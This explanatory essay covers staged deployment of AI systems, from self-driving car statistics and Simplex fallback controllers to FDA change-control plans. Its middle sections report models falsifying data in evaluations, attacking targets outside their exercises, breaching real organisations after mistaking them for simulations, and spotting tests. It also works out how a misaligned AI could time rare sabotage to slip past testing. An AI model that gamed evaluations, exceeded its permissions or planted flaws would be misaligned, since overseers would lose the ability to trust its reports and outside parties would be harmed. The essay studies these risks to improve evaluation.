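Self-driving cars are the most complete working example of moving an AI from simulation to the real world in stages. In a simulator, engineers can replay a near miss hundreds of times, changing a cyclist's speed or the lighting. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a new simulator based on Genie 3 in February 2026.

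Cars that do well in simulation still need supervision on real streets. When Waymo enters a new city, human drivers first drive its cars to map the streets, then specialists test the automated driving, and a commercial service may follow, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The company, which plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, repeats these stages in each new city rather than assuming that its success in Phoenix will carry over.

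*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day.

By the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five metropolitan areas. The company reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death.

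The human figure is partly an estimate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that Waymo uses police reports and local mileage, then applies a 32% correction because people don't report every minor crash. Without the correction, the human rate would be between 2.6 and 2.9, depending on how Waymo applies it, and Waymo's rate would still be about three-quarters lower. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, which may also lower Waymo's injury rate because there are fewer people to injure in a crash.

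The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, checked Waymo's record independently. Clubic reports that its July 2026 study covered 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The study found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The sample there was probably small because Waymo had not yet opened its service to the public, but the result supports testing each city separately.

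Some critics accept the numbers but question the comparison. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the difference might mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that summary figures can serve as public relations and hide unusual failures. IIHS president David Harkey says current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

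Federal rules require Waymo to report every contact with a vehicle, person or object. Infobae counts 797 such crashes in six months. The count alone is a poor measure of harm, since only about 10.7% of reported collisions between June 2025 and May 2026 caused any injury, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a report from a Tucson newspaper.

### What a real gate needs

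A gate is a decision between two stages about whether a system may move on to the next. The criteria have to be set before the results are known, because a company that has spent years on a system will be tempted to call whatever it achieved good enough. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes that developers write a structured argument that their AI is safe, starting by defining the whole system and the deployment decision. Developers can argue that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. Simulated tests could support any of the first three claims, although support for the third depends heavily on whether the AI behaves the same way when it knows it is being tested.

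Each stage must also be able to test its criteria. If a harm occurs at a constant rate of *r* per million miles, the chance of driving *m* million miles without it is e^(−*r·m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*r*. A car that drives that far without causing the harm therefore has a rate below the benchmark *r*, with 95% confidence. In the table, the rates for the first two harms are Waymo's human benchmarks, and the third is an assumption.

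| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without a single case |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury, five areas | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death, Phoenix | 0.10 | 30 million |
| Fatal crash (assumed) | 0.01 | 300 million |

A small trial can show that a self-driving car causes fewer ordinary injuries, but showing that it causes fewer deaths requires a large service. Clubic notes that Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. Each gate therefore has to rely partly on evidence about milder, more common harms, and the next stage has to stay small enough to limit the damage from an undiscovered danger. Counting failures can't be used to assess the risk of a disaster that must not happen even once.

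Someone also needs the authority to refuse to let an AI move to the next stage, and it should not be the company that loses money by waiting. California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. In October 2023, the state suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Officials also accused Cruise of withholding footage of the dragging, so whoever decides whether a system advances needs independent access to the evidence. Infobae reports that some of the largest American cities are still reluctant to admit Waymo because of traffic disruption and the possible loss of driving jobs. An authority can therefore delay a system to give people time to adjust, even after the system has passed its safety tests.

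Finally, developers must be able to withdraw an AI from real-world use after releasing it. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents at freeway construction sites in Phoenix, so the pause there was a precaution, and the cars continued to serve ordinary streets.

Developers would need a similar arrangement for each barrier they removed as an AI left its simulated world. They would have to save a copy of the AI before telling it about the real world, because they could not easily make it forget afterward. They would also have to keep the previous system in service until the new one had proved reliable. The strictest check has to come before a company publishes a model's weights, because the company cannot take them back.

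## What does good behaviour in a simulation prove?

Developers who release an AI because it behaved well in a virtual world assume that an unsafe AI would have behaved differently there. If most unsafe systems would have passed the same tests, passing them is only weak evidence that an AI is safe.

Suppose that 10% of candidate systems are unsafe, that safe systems always pass and that unsafe ones pass with probability *q*. The chance that a system is unsafe even though it has passed is:

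P(unsafe | pass) = 0.1·q / (0.1·q + 0.9)

If a system has a 10% chance of being unsafe before testing, and safe systems always pass, the effect of a pass depends on how often unsafe systems also pass. A pass lowers the chance that the system is unsafe only to about 9.5% if unsafe systems pass 95% of the time, but to about 2.2% if they pass 20% of the time.

An unsafe system may pass because it fails too rarely for the developers to see it happen, because the simulation leaves out whatever triggers the failure, or because the system recognises the test and behaves well until it is over.

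### How many trials are enough?

The rule that gave the mileage needed to test self-driving cars also applies to separate trials. Developers who see no failures in *n* independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so they need about 3,000 clean trials to claim a rate under 1 in 1,000.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high, because a system that people use 10,000 times a day would fail about 10 times a day.

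Small tests can easily miss failures in the best current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, describes tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems. In one simulated research task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

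Apollo also ran the task with prompts that explained the harm false data would do. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 of these runs, so its rate with those prompts was probably below 1 in 6,700, compared with about 1 in 590 without the explanation. The 3/*n* rule applies only to situations like those in the trials, and changing the wording of a prompt can be enough to make the situation different.

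The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw a similar effect. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra acted maliciously against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Developers who tested only the second wording would have greatly underestimated the danger of the first.

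The trials must also be independent. For example, the 3,000 *ShutdownMod* tests that four models passed without a failure used only 50 recordings. If tests on the same recording always turn out the same way, the 3,000 tests count as only 50 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 6%. Developers can easily get a large *n* by running thousands of copies of one virtual world, but they would learn much more from thousands of different worlds.

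### When the simulation differs from reality

The simulation gap is the difference between how a system behaves in a simulation and in reality. Roboticists can measure it by running the same control program in both. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) did this with a cheap 3D-printed robot arm and a detailed simulated copy. Five programs, none trained on real data from that set-up, had to do jobs such as putting an object in a bin or placing it between two others. The 45 arrangements of household objects were the same in the simulation and on a real table.

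| Control program | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 |

Every program did worse in reality than in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points, partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and the arm easily knocked it out of place. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of the nine real ones. More simulated attempts would not have revealed the problem, because the bin would have had the wrong weight in all of them.

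The simulation ranked the five programs correctly, although five is a small sample. It could therefore help developers choose between designs, as Cannell's simulated societies are supposed to. At a gate, however, developers have to decide whether the chosen design is good enough to release, and the simulated success rates were too optimistic for that.

Simulations can also underestimate how well a system performs in reality. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports a program that stacked dishes successfully in 100% of real attempts but only 34% of simulated ones. In *X2Real* (2026), simulated and real success rates on general tasks were closely correlated (0.96), but a program that placed a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts never succeeded in simulation. That program had learned from real data, whereas Hickok's had trained in simulation. Systems may do best in the kind of world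 where they learned. If so, tests in a virtual world will tend to overrate an AI that was developed in one.

A simulator that proved accurate once may not stay accurate. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897 between simulated and real success, even with soft objects, which are hard to simulate. But Hickok cites a study that compared an established simulator with new real trials and found that their rankings of the best programs agreed only weakly. In *HANDFUL* (2026), nine grasping programs all did well in simulation, but their performance varied widely on a real robot, so their simulated scores were of almost no use in predicting which would fail.

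Simulations for language models also differ from real use. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra redo the last step of each, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. To check realism, OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

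In this simulation, a monitor flagged serious misconduct by Astra in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no cases in the most severe category, misconduct as part of a broader plan. By the 3/*n* rule, Astra's rate of such cases is probably below 1 in 18,000, if the monitor would have detected them and future tasks resemble those of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI treated the results more as evidence about use inside the company than about use by the public.

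Both the robot studies and OpenAI's check needed real behaviour to compare with the simulation. Nobody has a real record of an AI deciding whether to seize control of a power grid, and nobody should create one to validate a simulator. This makes the simulation gap hardest to measure for the disasters that virtual-world development is mainly meant to prevent.

### When the AI recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A system can exploit a test without being conscious or very intelligent. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced the exhaust fumes.

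In the worked example, evaluation awareness could make the better test as weak as the worse one. Only 20% of unsafe systems pass the better test. If 15 out of 16 unsafe systems learned to recognise it and behaved well whenever they did, 95% would pass. The simulation would be as accurate as before, but the developers would learn almost nothing from a pass.

Researchers can measure a model's ability to tell tests from real use by asking it directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After reading each record, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or was an assessment. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

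Li and colleagues summarised the results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and telling the two apart perfectly gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. In 2025 Needham and colleagues had reported up to 0.83 for nine models on 1,000 records, and 0.95 when the records showed agents at work. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable, because the choice of questions alone can change a model's score by up to 0.08.

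These experiments measure whether a model can spot a test when somebody asks about it. The same model may never consider the possibility during its work, so researchers also read the reasoning that models write before they act. In 2025 Apollo found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of runs in some experiments on scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such comments rose from 20% to 80% while it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5.

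In Apollo's 2026 tests, Astra made similar comments in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest setting. The older GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7% of samples at the same high setting. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misconduct it had observed, including 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs, were not substantial evidence about Astra's behaviour in either direction. Running enough tests to reveal rare failures doesn't help much if the model recognises half of them as tests.

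Models are less likely to suspect a test when it is built from real work, but they sometimes still do. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Across all tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer, so suspicion stated in its reasoning does not explain its better behaviour.

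A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so, and that suspicion might affect its behaviour. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model mentioned testing about as often in most of its safety tests as in ordinary use, but acknowledges that silence does not prove a model is unaware. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 calls their evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". Researchers can look for unspoken awareness inside a model if they have access to its weights. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six such models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7.

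Models do not always behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic found that recognising tests had only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that how well a model detects a test can differ considerably from how much its behaviour changes, so developers should measure both. They can do this by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and running the test again. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which doing this changed how safely models behaved, which suggests that awareness was affecting the original results.

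Astra's headline safety result shows how hard good behaviour in a simulation can be to interpret. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would attack something outside its assignment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, questions this evidence, partly because of evaluation awareness. AISI's exercises support some caution, since Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of the runs that left the question of internet access open. Those exercises were also simulated, so neither result settles what Astra would do in reality.

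Developers can remove some clues that a scenario is a test, such as a fictional company with an implausible name, but the task itself is harder to disguise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks that matter arise only in high-stakes work that people probably don't yet give to AI. A model given such work therefore has good reason to suspect a test, even if the details are convincing.

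### Can doubt keep an AI honest?

An AI that suspects a test but is not sure may behave well just in case. Suppose it would gain *G* from misconduct in reality and lose *L* if its developers caught it in a simulation. If it believes that its situation is real with probability *p*, misconduct is worthwhile only if *p·G* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*L*, which means:

p > L / (G + L)

If the loss is nine times the gain, the AI misbehaves only when it is more than 90% sure that the situation is real. The developers therefore need a simulation good enough to keep the AI from becoming that confident, even if it isn't perfect.

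Using tests to deter an AI from misbehaving is hard because most systems spend far more time in use than in testing. If an AI knows that it will face 1,000 tests and 10,000 real tasks, and can't tell them apart, any given task is real with a probability of about 91%. To deter it, the loss from being caught in a test has to be at least ten times the gain from misbehaving in a real task. Developers can strengthen the deterrent by running more tests or making the consequences of getting caught more severe.

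Kovařík and colleagues examine what an AI loses if it is caught misbehaving. In their example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and releases it only if it never plants a security flaw. An AI with bad intentions gets one point for each flaw it plants in 10,000 real tasks and nothing for honest work. If the company catches it, the AI can't plant any more flaws. Avoiding detection therefore benefits the AI only if it plants flaws at some point, so perfect behaviour is not its best strategy.

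Because this AI can't distinguish tests from real tasks, it has to choose one probability *p* of planting a flaw and use it everywhere. Its expected score is the chance of passing all the tests multiplied by the number of flaws it plants afterwards:

(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000·p

The score is highest when *p* is 1/1,001. The AI then has about a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes it plants about 10 flaws. From the clean record, the company can conclude only that the rate of misconduct is below 3 in 1,000, and the AI's rate is about 1 in 1,000. In the earlier example, where 10% of systems were unsafe, if unsafe systems passed 37% of the time, a pass would lower the probability that a system is unsafe from 10% to about 4%.

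If the company ran 10,000 tests, the AI would lower its rate to about 1 in 10,000. Its chance of passing would still be about 37%, but it would then plant only one flaw on average. More tests therefore reduce the harm this AI does without making the company more likely to catch it.

The result changes sharply if the AI also values honest work. In the same model, if the AI values an honestly completed task even a thousandth as much as a planted flaw, its best strategy when facing 1,000 tests is never to plant one. Passing the tests then gives it 10,000 tasks it would like to keep, and it could lose them all by planting a single flaw. This supports the deterrence argument, but only for an AI that can't tell tests from reality and whose misconduct the company always recognises.

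Kovařík and colleagues show what happens when an AI occasionally sees proof of whether it is in a test or in real use. If it expects such proof to appear at some point in real use, for example a news event that nobody could have invented in advance, it can behave perfectly until then. It passes every test, so adding more tests doesn't help. If proof is more likely to appear in tests, the AI takes the absence of proof as a sign that it is free to misbehave. Developers can then catch it by making sure that some tests contain no such proof.

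Virtual-world development makes it difficult to keep an AI unsure whether it is being tested. Chalmers's plan is to remove the barriers one by one, and an AI that has just received control of a real machine may well conclude that the tests are over. Its developers would need to keep testing it after release, in situations that look like its ordinary work.

An AI could also do harm that its evaluators can't recognise as deliberate, such as leaving a security flaw that looks like an honest mistake. Doubt about whether a situation is real gives it no reason to avoid this, because it doesn't expect to get caught either way.

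### Tests that reached real systems

The deterrence argument depends on an AI being more careful when it suspects it is in a simulation. But an AI may be less careful, because it concludes that nothing it does there has consequences. Such an AI would be dangerous if it mistook the real world for a simulation.

Something like this may have happened in 2026, when models being tested reached the systems of real organisations. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Both companies then paused some of their work. AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, models from developers other than OpenAI had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then gone beyond what they were allowed to do.

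In AISI's own exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. AISI did not know how far this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacked only targets that it had correctly identified as fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger in reality. But if it could also mistake a real target for a fake one, as those other models apparently had, it might attack the real target too.

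The more closely a simulation resembles reality, the more informative its results are, but the more easily a model can mistake a real system for part of the exercise. The incidents also undermine the idea that virtual-world development is a harmless first stage, because they affected outside organisations before the developers had decided whether the behaviour they were testing was safe. Controlling a system's release offers no protection if the system can already act on the real world during testing.

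Developers can't rely on an AI to respect a boundary that it believes is part of a game, so they have to test the boundary separately, before they put a capable AI behind it. AISI avoided this problem by having other language models invent every response that Astra received, so Astra couldn't reach a real network. This made the exercises safer but less realistic, and Astra sometimes noticed inaccuracies in the invented responses.

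## Can an AI system be replaced one part at a time?

Tests in a simulation cannot establish how a new AI will behave in reality, so developers have good reason to deploy it in small, reversible steps. To do that, they need a system whose parts can be replaced separately and an old version that still works if they have to restore it.

### What comes apart

Consider an AI agent that answers customers' emails for an online shop. The table lists its components.

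| Component | What it does | Can developers change it separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes text and chooses actions | Yes, but normally only as one block |
| Adapter | Adjusts the model with a small set of extra weights | Yes, but it fits only one model |
| Instructions | Tell the model how to treat customers | Yes, within minutes, though one line can affect every reply |
| Memory | Holds notes and past orders | Yes, but notes from a new model remain after a return to the old one |
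| Tools and credentials | Let the agent send mail or pay refunds | Yes, one at a time |
| Safety filter | Blocks forbidden requests and replies | Yes |
| Control software | Passes text between the other parts | Yes, like ordinary software |

Companies already change some of these parts separately, as Anthropic did when it brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new filter instead of a new model.

Most of what the agent can do comes from the model, so moving to a new generation of model is one large step even if developers handle everything else carefully. They can make the change more gradual by limiting what the new model is allowed to do at first. For example, it might draft replies for a month before it is allowed to send them, then send them for another month before it is allowed to pay refunds.

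### A simple controller behind a clever one

Engineers faced a similar problem with aircraft and factories, where they wanted to try new control software without risking a crash. They developed the Simplex architecture, which combines two programs so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the architecture to work on testing new controllers and updating control systems while they run. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out its principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

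*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Engineers have a slow program they have proved correct and a fast one they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A small verified checker then reads the result once to see whether it is in order. If the fast program gets it wrong or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The answer is always correct, so engineers can replace the fast program as often as they like.

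A command to a moving machine is harder to check, because its effect depends on what the machine does next. The monitor in a Simplex system therefore checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the machine safe after the command. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable region *R* as the largest set of states that satisfies two conditions:

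s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R, and R ∩ U = ∅

Here *β*(*s*) is the trusted controller's action in state *s*, *f* gives the state that follows an action, and *U* is the set of unsafe states. No state in *R* is unsafe, and once the machine is in *R*, the trusted controller can keep it there. The untrusted controller may take an action only if the next state is also in *R*.

Their simplest example is a small ground vehicle, or rover, whose trusted controller does nothing but brake. At speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a*, it can avoid a collision if its stopping distance is shorter than the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle:

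v²/(2a) < d

For example, suppose the rover drives towards a wall at 5 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared and chooses an action every half second. It needs 6.25 metres to stop. At 9 metres from the wall, the untrusted controller selects "keep going", which would bring the rover to 6.5 metres, so the monitor allows it. Another half second would bring the rover to 4 metres, too close to stop in time, so the monitor hands over to the trusted controller, and the rover stops 25 centimetres from the wall. If the monitor had waited until the rover left the recoverable region, the rover could not have stopped before the wall.

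For machines with more variables, engineers can approximate the motion with linear equations and calculate a matrix *P* such that the trusted controller can recover from every state *x* with xᵀPx < 1. With two variables, this region is the inside of an ellipse. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) reports that engineers have used the method for systems as complicated as automated landing manoeuvres for an F-16 fighter. The guarantee holds only while the trusted controller and the monitor keep running, and a fault in the operating system can crash either of them. Abdi and colleagues therefore add a restart of the whole computer from a read-only copy, fast enough that the machine misses no deadline.

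The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha says the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the older controller can handle. An AI company could similarly keep its previous model as a fallback, but a model used for one year offers much less reassurance than control laws used for 25.

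In the original Simplex design, the trusted controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. Phan and colleagues wanted to retrain the untrusted controller and let it return, so they compared two ways of training a controller to balance a pendulum upright. One method replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one and trained the controller on the safe action. The other penalised the controller for choosing the unrecoverable action. Both kinds of controller were then tested without help from 1,000 starting positions. Those trained on substituted actions made an unrecoverable choice in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. A part that works well while a backup corrects its mistakes may never have learned to work without that backup, so developers should also test it alone in a simulation.

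### Watching first, then serving a few

A new part can run in parallel with the old one before it is allowed to act. In Phan and colleagues' design, the untrusted controller runs in "shadow mode" while the trusted one is in control, and a simulation calculates what each action the untrusted controller proposes would have done one step later. At the online shop, a new model could receive a copy of every email and write a reply that nobody sends. Staff would compare its replies with the old model's.

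Shadow mode, which runs the new model in parallel with the old one, works best for single decisions. If the old model offers a customer a refund and the new one would have asked for a photograph of the damage, nobody learns how the customer would have answered. The longer the task, the further what the new model would have done diverges from what happened, so shadow mode reveals least about the long, independent work in which agents are most useful.

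Developers can next release the part to a small share of users. Suppose the shop's software handles 1 million requests a day, a new filter fails on 1 in 10,000 of them, and complaints take a week to reach the right team. The filter would fail 700 times in that week if every user had it, but only seven times if 1% of users did. Partial release helps because of this delay. If the team withdrew the filter immediately after the first failure, there would be one failure in either case.

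Rare problems also take longer to appear in a small release. If a system handles a million requests a day, a failure that affects one request in a million would appear about once every 100 days at a 1% share, so the team has to widen the release before it knows about such failures. Some dangers do not appear in a small release at all. One trading agent that sells when prices fall does little harm, but a million identical agents could cause a crash.

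### Does the model itself divide?

Adapters are the easiest way to change part of a model. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large table of weights, *W*. Instead of altering *W*, developers can train two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*, and use:

W′ = W + B·A

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter made of a *B* with eight columns and an *A* with eight rows contains 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so the adapter is a good candidate for staged replacement. However, a small adapter can have large effects, because it changes what the layer does with every input.

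Developers can also replace larger parts. Many language models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of several subnetworks, called experts. Developers normally train the experts and the router together, so if one expert is removed, the rest may not work as before. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) trained the experts separately, starting from a model with 7 billion weights trained on public text. Each expert began as a copy of part of that model and was trained on one subject alongside the original, which stayed frozen. Because every expert learned to work with the same original, the experts could also work with each other. Developers can add or remove an expert by adding or removing its row in the router.

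The table shows results from a version with experts in maths, code and educational text, averaged over 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Maths expert alone | 42.5 | 50.4 |
| Code expert alone | 27.5 | 6.0 |
| Combined, experts not trained with the frozen model | 38.8 | 19.3 |
| Combined, as designed | 46.7 | 51.5 |
| Combined, with extra training of the router | 47.8 | 50.7 |
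| Ordinary mixture trained on everything together, with twice the computing | 51.5 | 53.4 |

Separately trained parts can therefore work together, but only if they have trained with a common partner. Modularity seems to lower performance. The ordinary mixture scored 3.7 points more, although it used twice the computing. With equal computing but half the data, it scored only 46.3. These models are small by current standards, and the gap may differ in the largest ones.

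Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, compared with 1 trillion for the public model, so replacing one expert takes far less training than resetting and retraining all the weights. Replacing the public model would probably mean retraining every expert as well, because they were all trained to work with it.

Shi and colleagues also built a version with seven added experts and then removed the one trained on news. The model got worse at writing news and stayed about as good at unrelated tasks. Removing the expert guarantees that its news data no longer affects the output, but the model can still write news, because the public model scored 76.0 on that task before any experts were added, compared with 80.7 for the full system. Removing an ability looks more feasible for maths, where the public model scored only 8.2 and the full system 48.5. But adding the maths expert alone also raised scores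 on a set of difficult reasoning problems from 35.7 to 45.6, so removing it would probably weaken other abilities too.

If someone tried to remove a dangerous ability, such as knowledge of how to make a pathogen, part of it might remain in the shared model, and the part they removed might include much of what makes the system useful to doctors.

### Parts that depend on each other

Replacing one component of an AI system may affect all the others, even if engineers can exchange it separately. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summarized this in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) as "changing anything changes everything". A learning system weights each input in light of the others, so if one input changes, the best weights for the others change too. Even an improvement can do harm, because a part that has learned to correct another's mistakes may keep making the same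 corrections after the mistakes have stopped.

At the online shop, developers might have tuned the filter to catch the phrases the old model used when it wrongly promised refunds. If a new model makes the same promise in different words, the unchanged filter misses it. Similarly, if mechanics fit the rover with brakes that slow it by only 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 8.3 metres to stop from the same speed. A monitor still set for the old brakes will let it get within 6.5 metres of the wall before braking, and it will crash.

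Testing every combination of old and new parts quickly becomes impractical. Five parts with two versions each allow 2⁵, or 32, combinations. If the developers replace the parts in a fixed order, the system passes through only six of them, including the all-old and all-new versions, and the developers can test all six beforehand. This works only if they also undo the replacements in reverse order. Suppose they have replaced the model, then the memory, then the filter, and now discover a fault in the model. If they restore the old model alone, they create a combination that nobody has tested. It is safer to restore the old filter and memory first, but this takes longer and gives up two improvements that may have worked well. A company that rents its model or tools from suppliers may not control the order, because a supplier can update a part without asking.

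Simplex avoids much of this testing because it doesn't matter what the untrusted part does as long as the system stays in the recoverable region. But nobody has a formula for that region when an AI agent does open-ended work. The rover's state is just a speed and some distances, while the state of an agent that negotiates with suppliers includes what it has told them, what they now believe and what they will do about it. There may also be no trusted controller to switch to, because no simple, proven program can negotiate in the agent's place, and stopping the agent halfway through a negotiation could be the most damaging option.

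Engineers can instead enforce a crude limit that they understand. Sha's example is a pump that gives a hospital patient more morphine at the press of a button. Nobody can guarantee that the patient won't press it too often, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. A company can similarly cap an agent's daily spending or require a person to approve every outgoing contract. Such limits still work when the model is replaced, but they block many harmless actions and cover only harms that somebody has thought of. For example, a spending cap doesn't stop an agent from insulting a customer or leaking a password.

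Some open-ended work does resemble sorting, in that a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a small program can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Developers could swap models freely for such tasks, but they have no comparable checker for advice, persuasion or management.

### Losing a point at a time

Staged replacement can also fail slowly, through updates that are each acceptable on their own. For example, if a system gets 90 out of 100 cases right, and each new version may get at most one fewer right than the version it replaces, the system could be down to 80 after ten updates.

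Drug regulators call this "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated ways of approving updates to medical AI and found that bio-creep regularly occurred under simple policies that did not control the overall rate of error. Harmful updates can also pass by chance. If a test wrongly approves 5% of harmful updates and a company proposes ten, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. A stricter test that approves only 0.5% of harmful updates reduces that chance to about 5%.

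Checks therefore need a fixed baseline. If every version must be within one point of the original, the system cannot fall below 89, however many updates it receives. The developers would have to keep the original version working and run it on the same new cases as its successor, because its old score came from different cases. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier methods of controlling error work only if the data always come from the same source. That assumption fails when a hospital buys a new scanner or the population it serves ages.

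US medical device law has a procedure for staged replacement. A manufacturer normally needs to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device. Under a provision Congress added in December 2022, the manufacturer can make changes without a new application if they follow a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has approved. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the agency's current advice on such plans for AI. A plan describes the intended changes, the test methods and pass marks for each, and their risks and benefits.

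The FDA's webinar on the guidance, *Final Guidance* (2025), gives the example of software that highlights possible cancers in images from patients given a special imaging drug. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to work faster if its accuracy stays above a set level. A version that is 20% faster and just as accurate can go straight into use. The manufacturer has to apply again to make the software work with a different dose of the drug, because the plan does not mention that change. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

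To guard against drift, the FDA asks manufacturers to compare each changed version with the unmodified device and to assess the combined effect of all the changes. Manufacturers often get a device approved by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market, and by law they may compare it only with the version of that device from before any changes under a plan. But once the FDA has cleared a changed version in a new application, that version can serve as the comparison for later devices.

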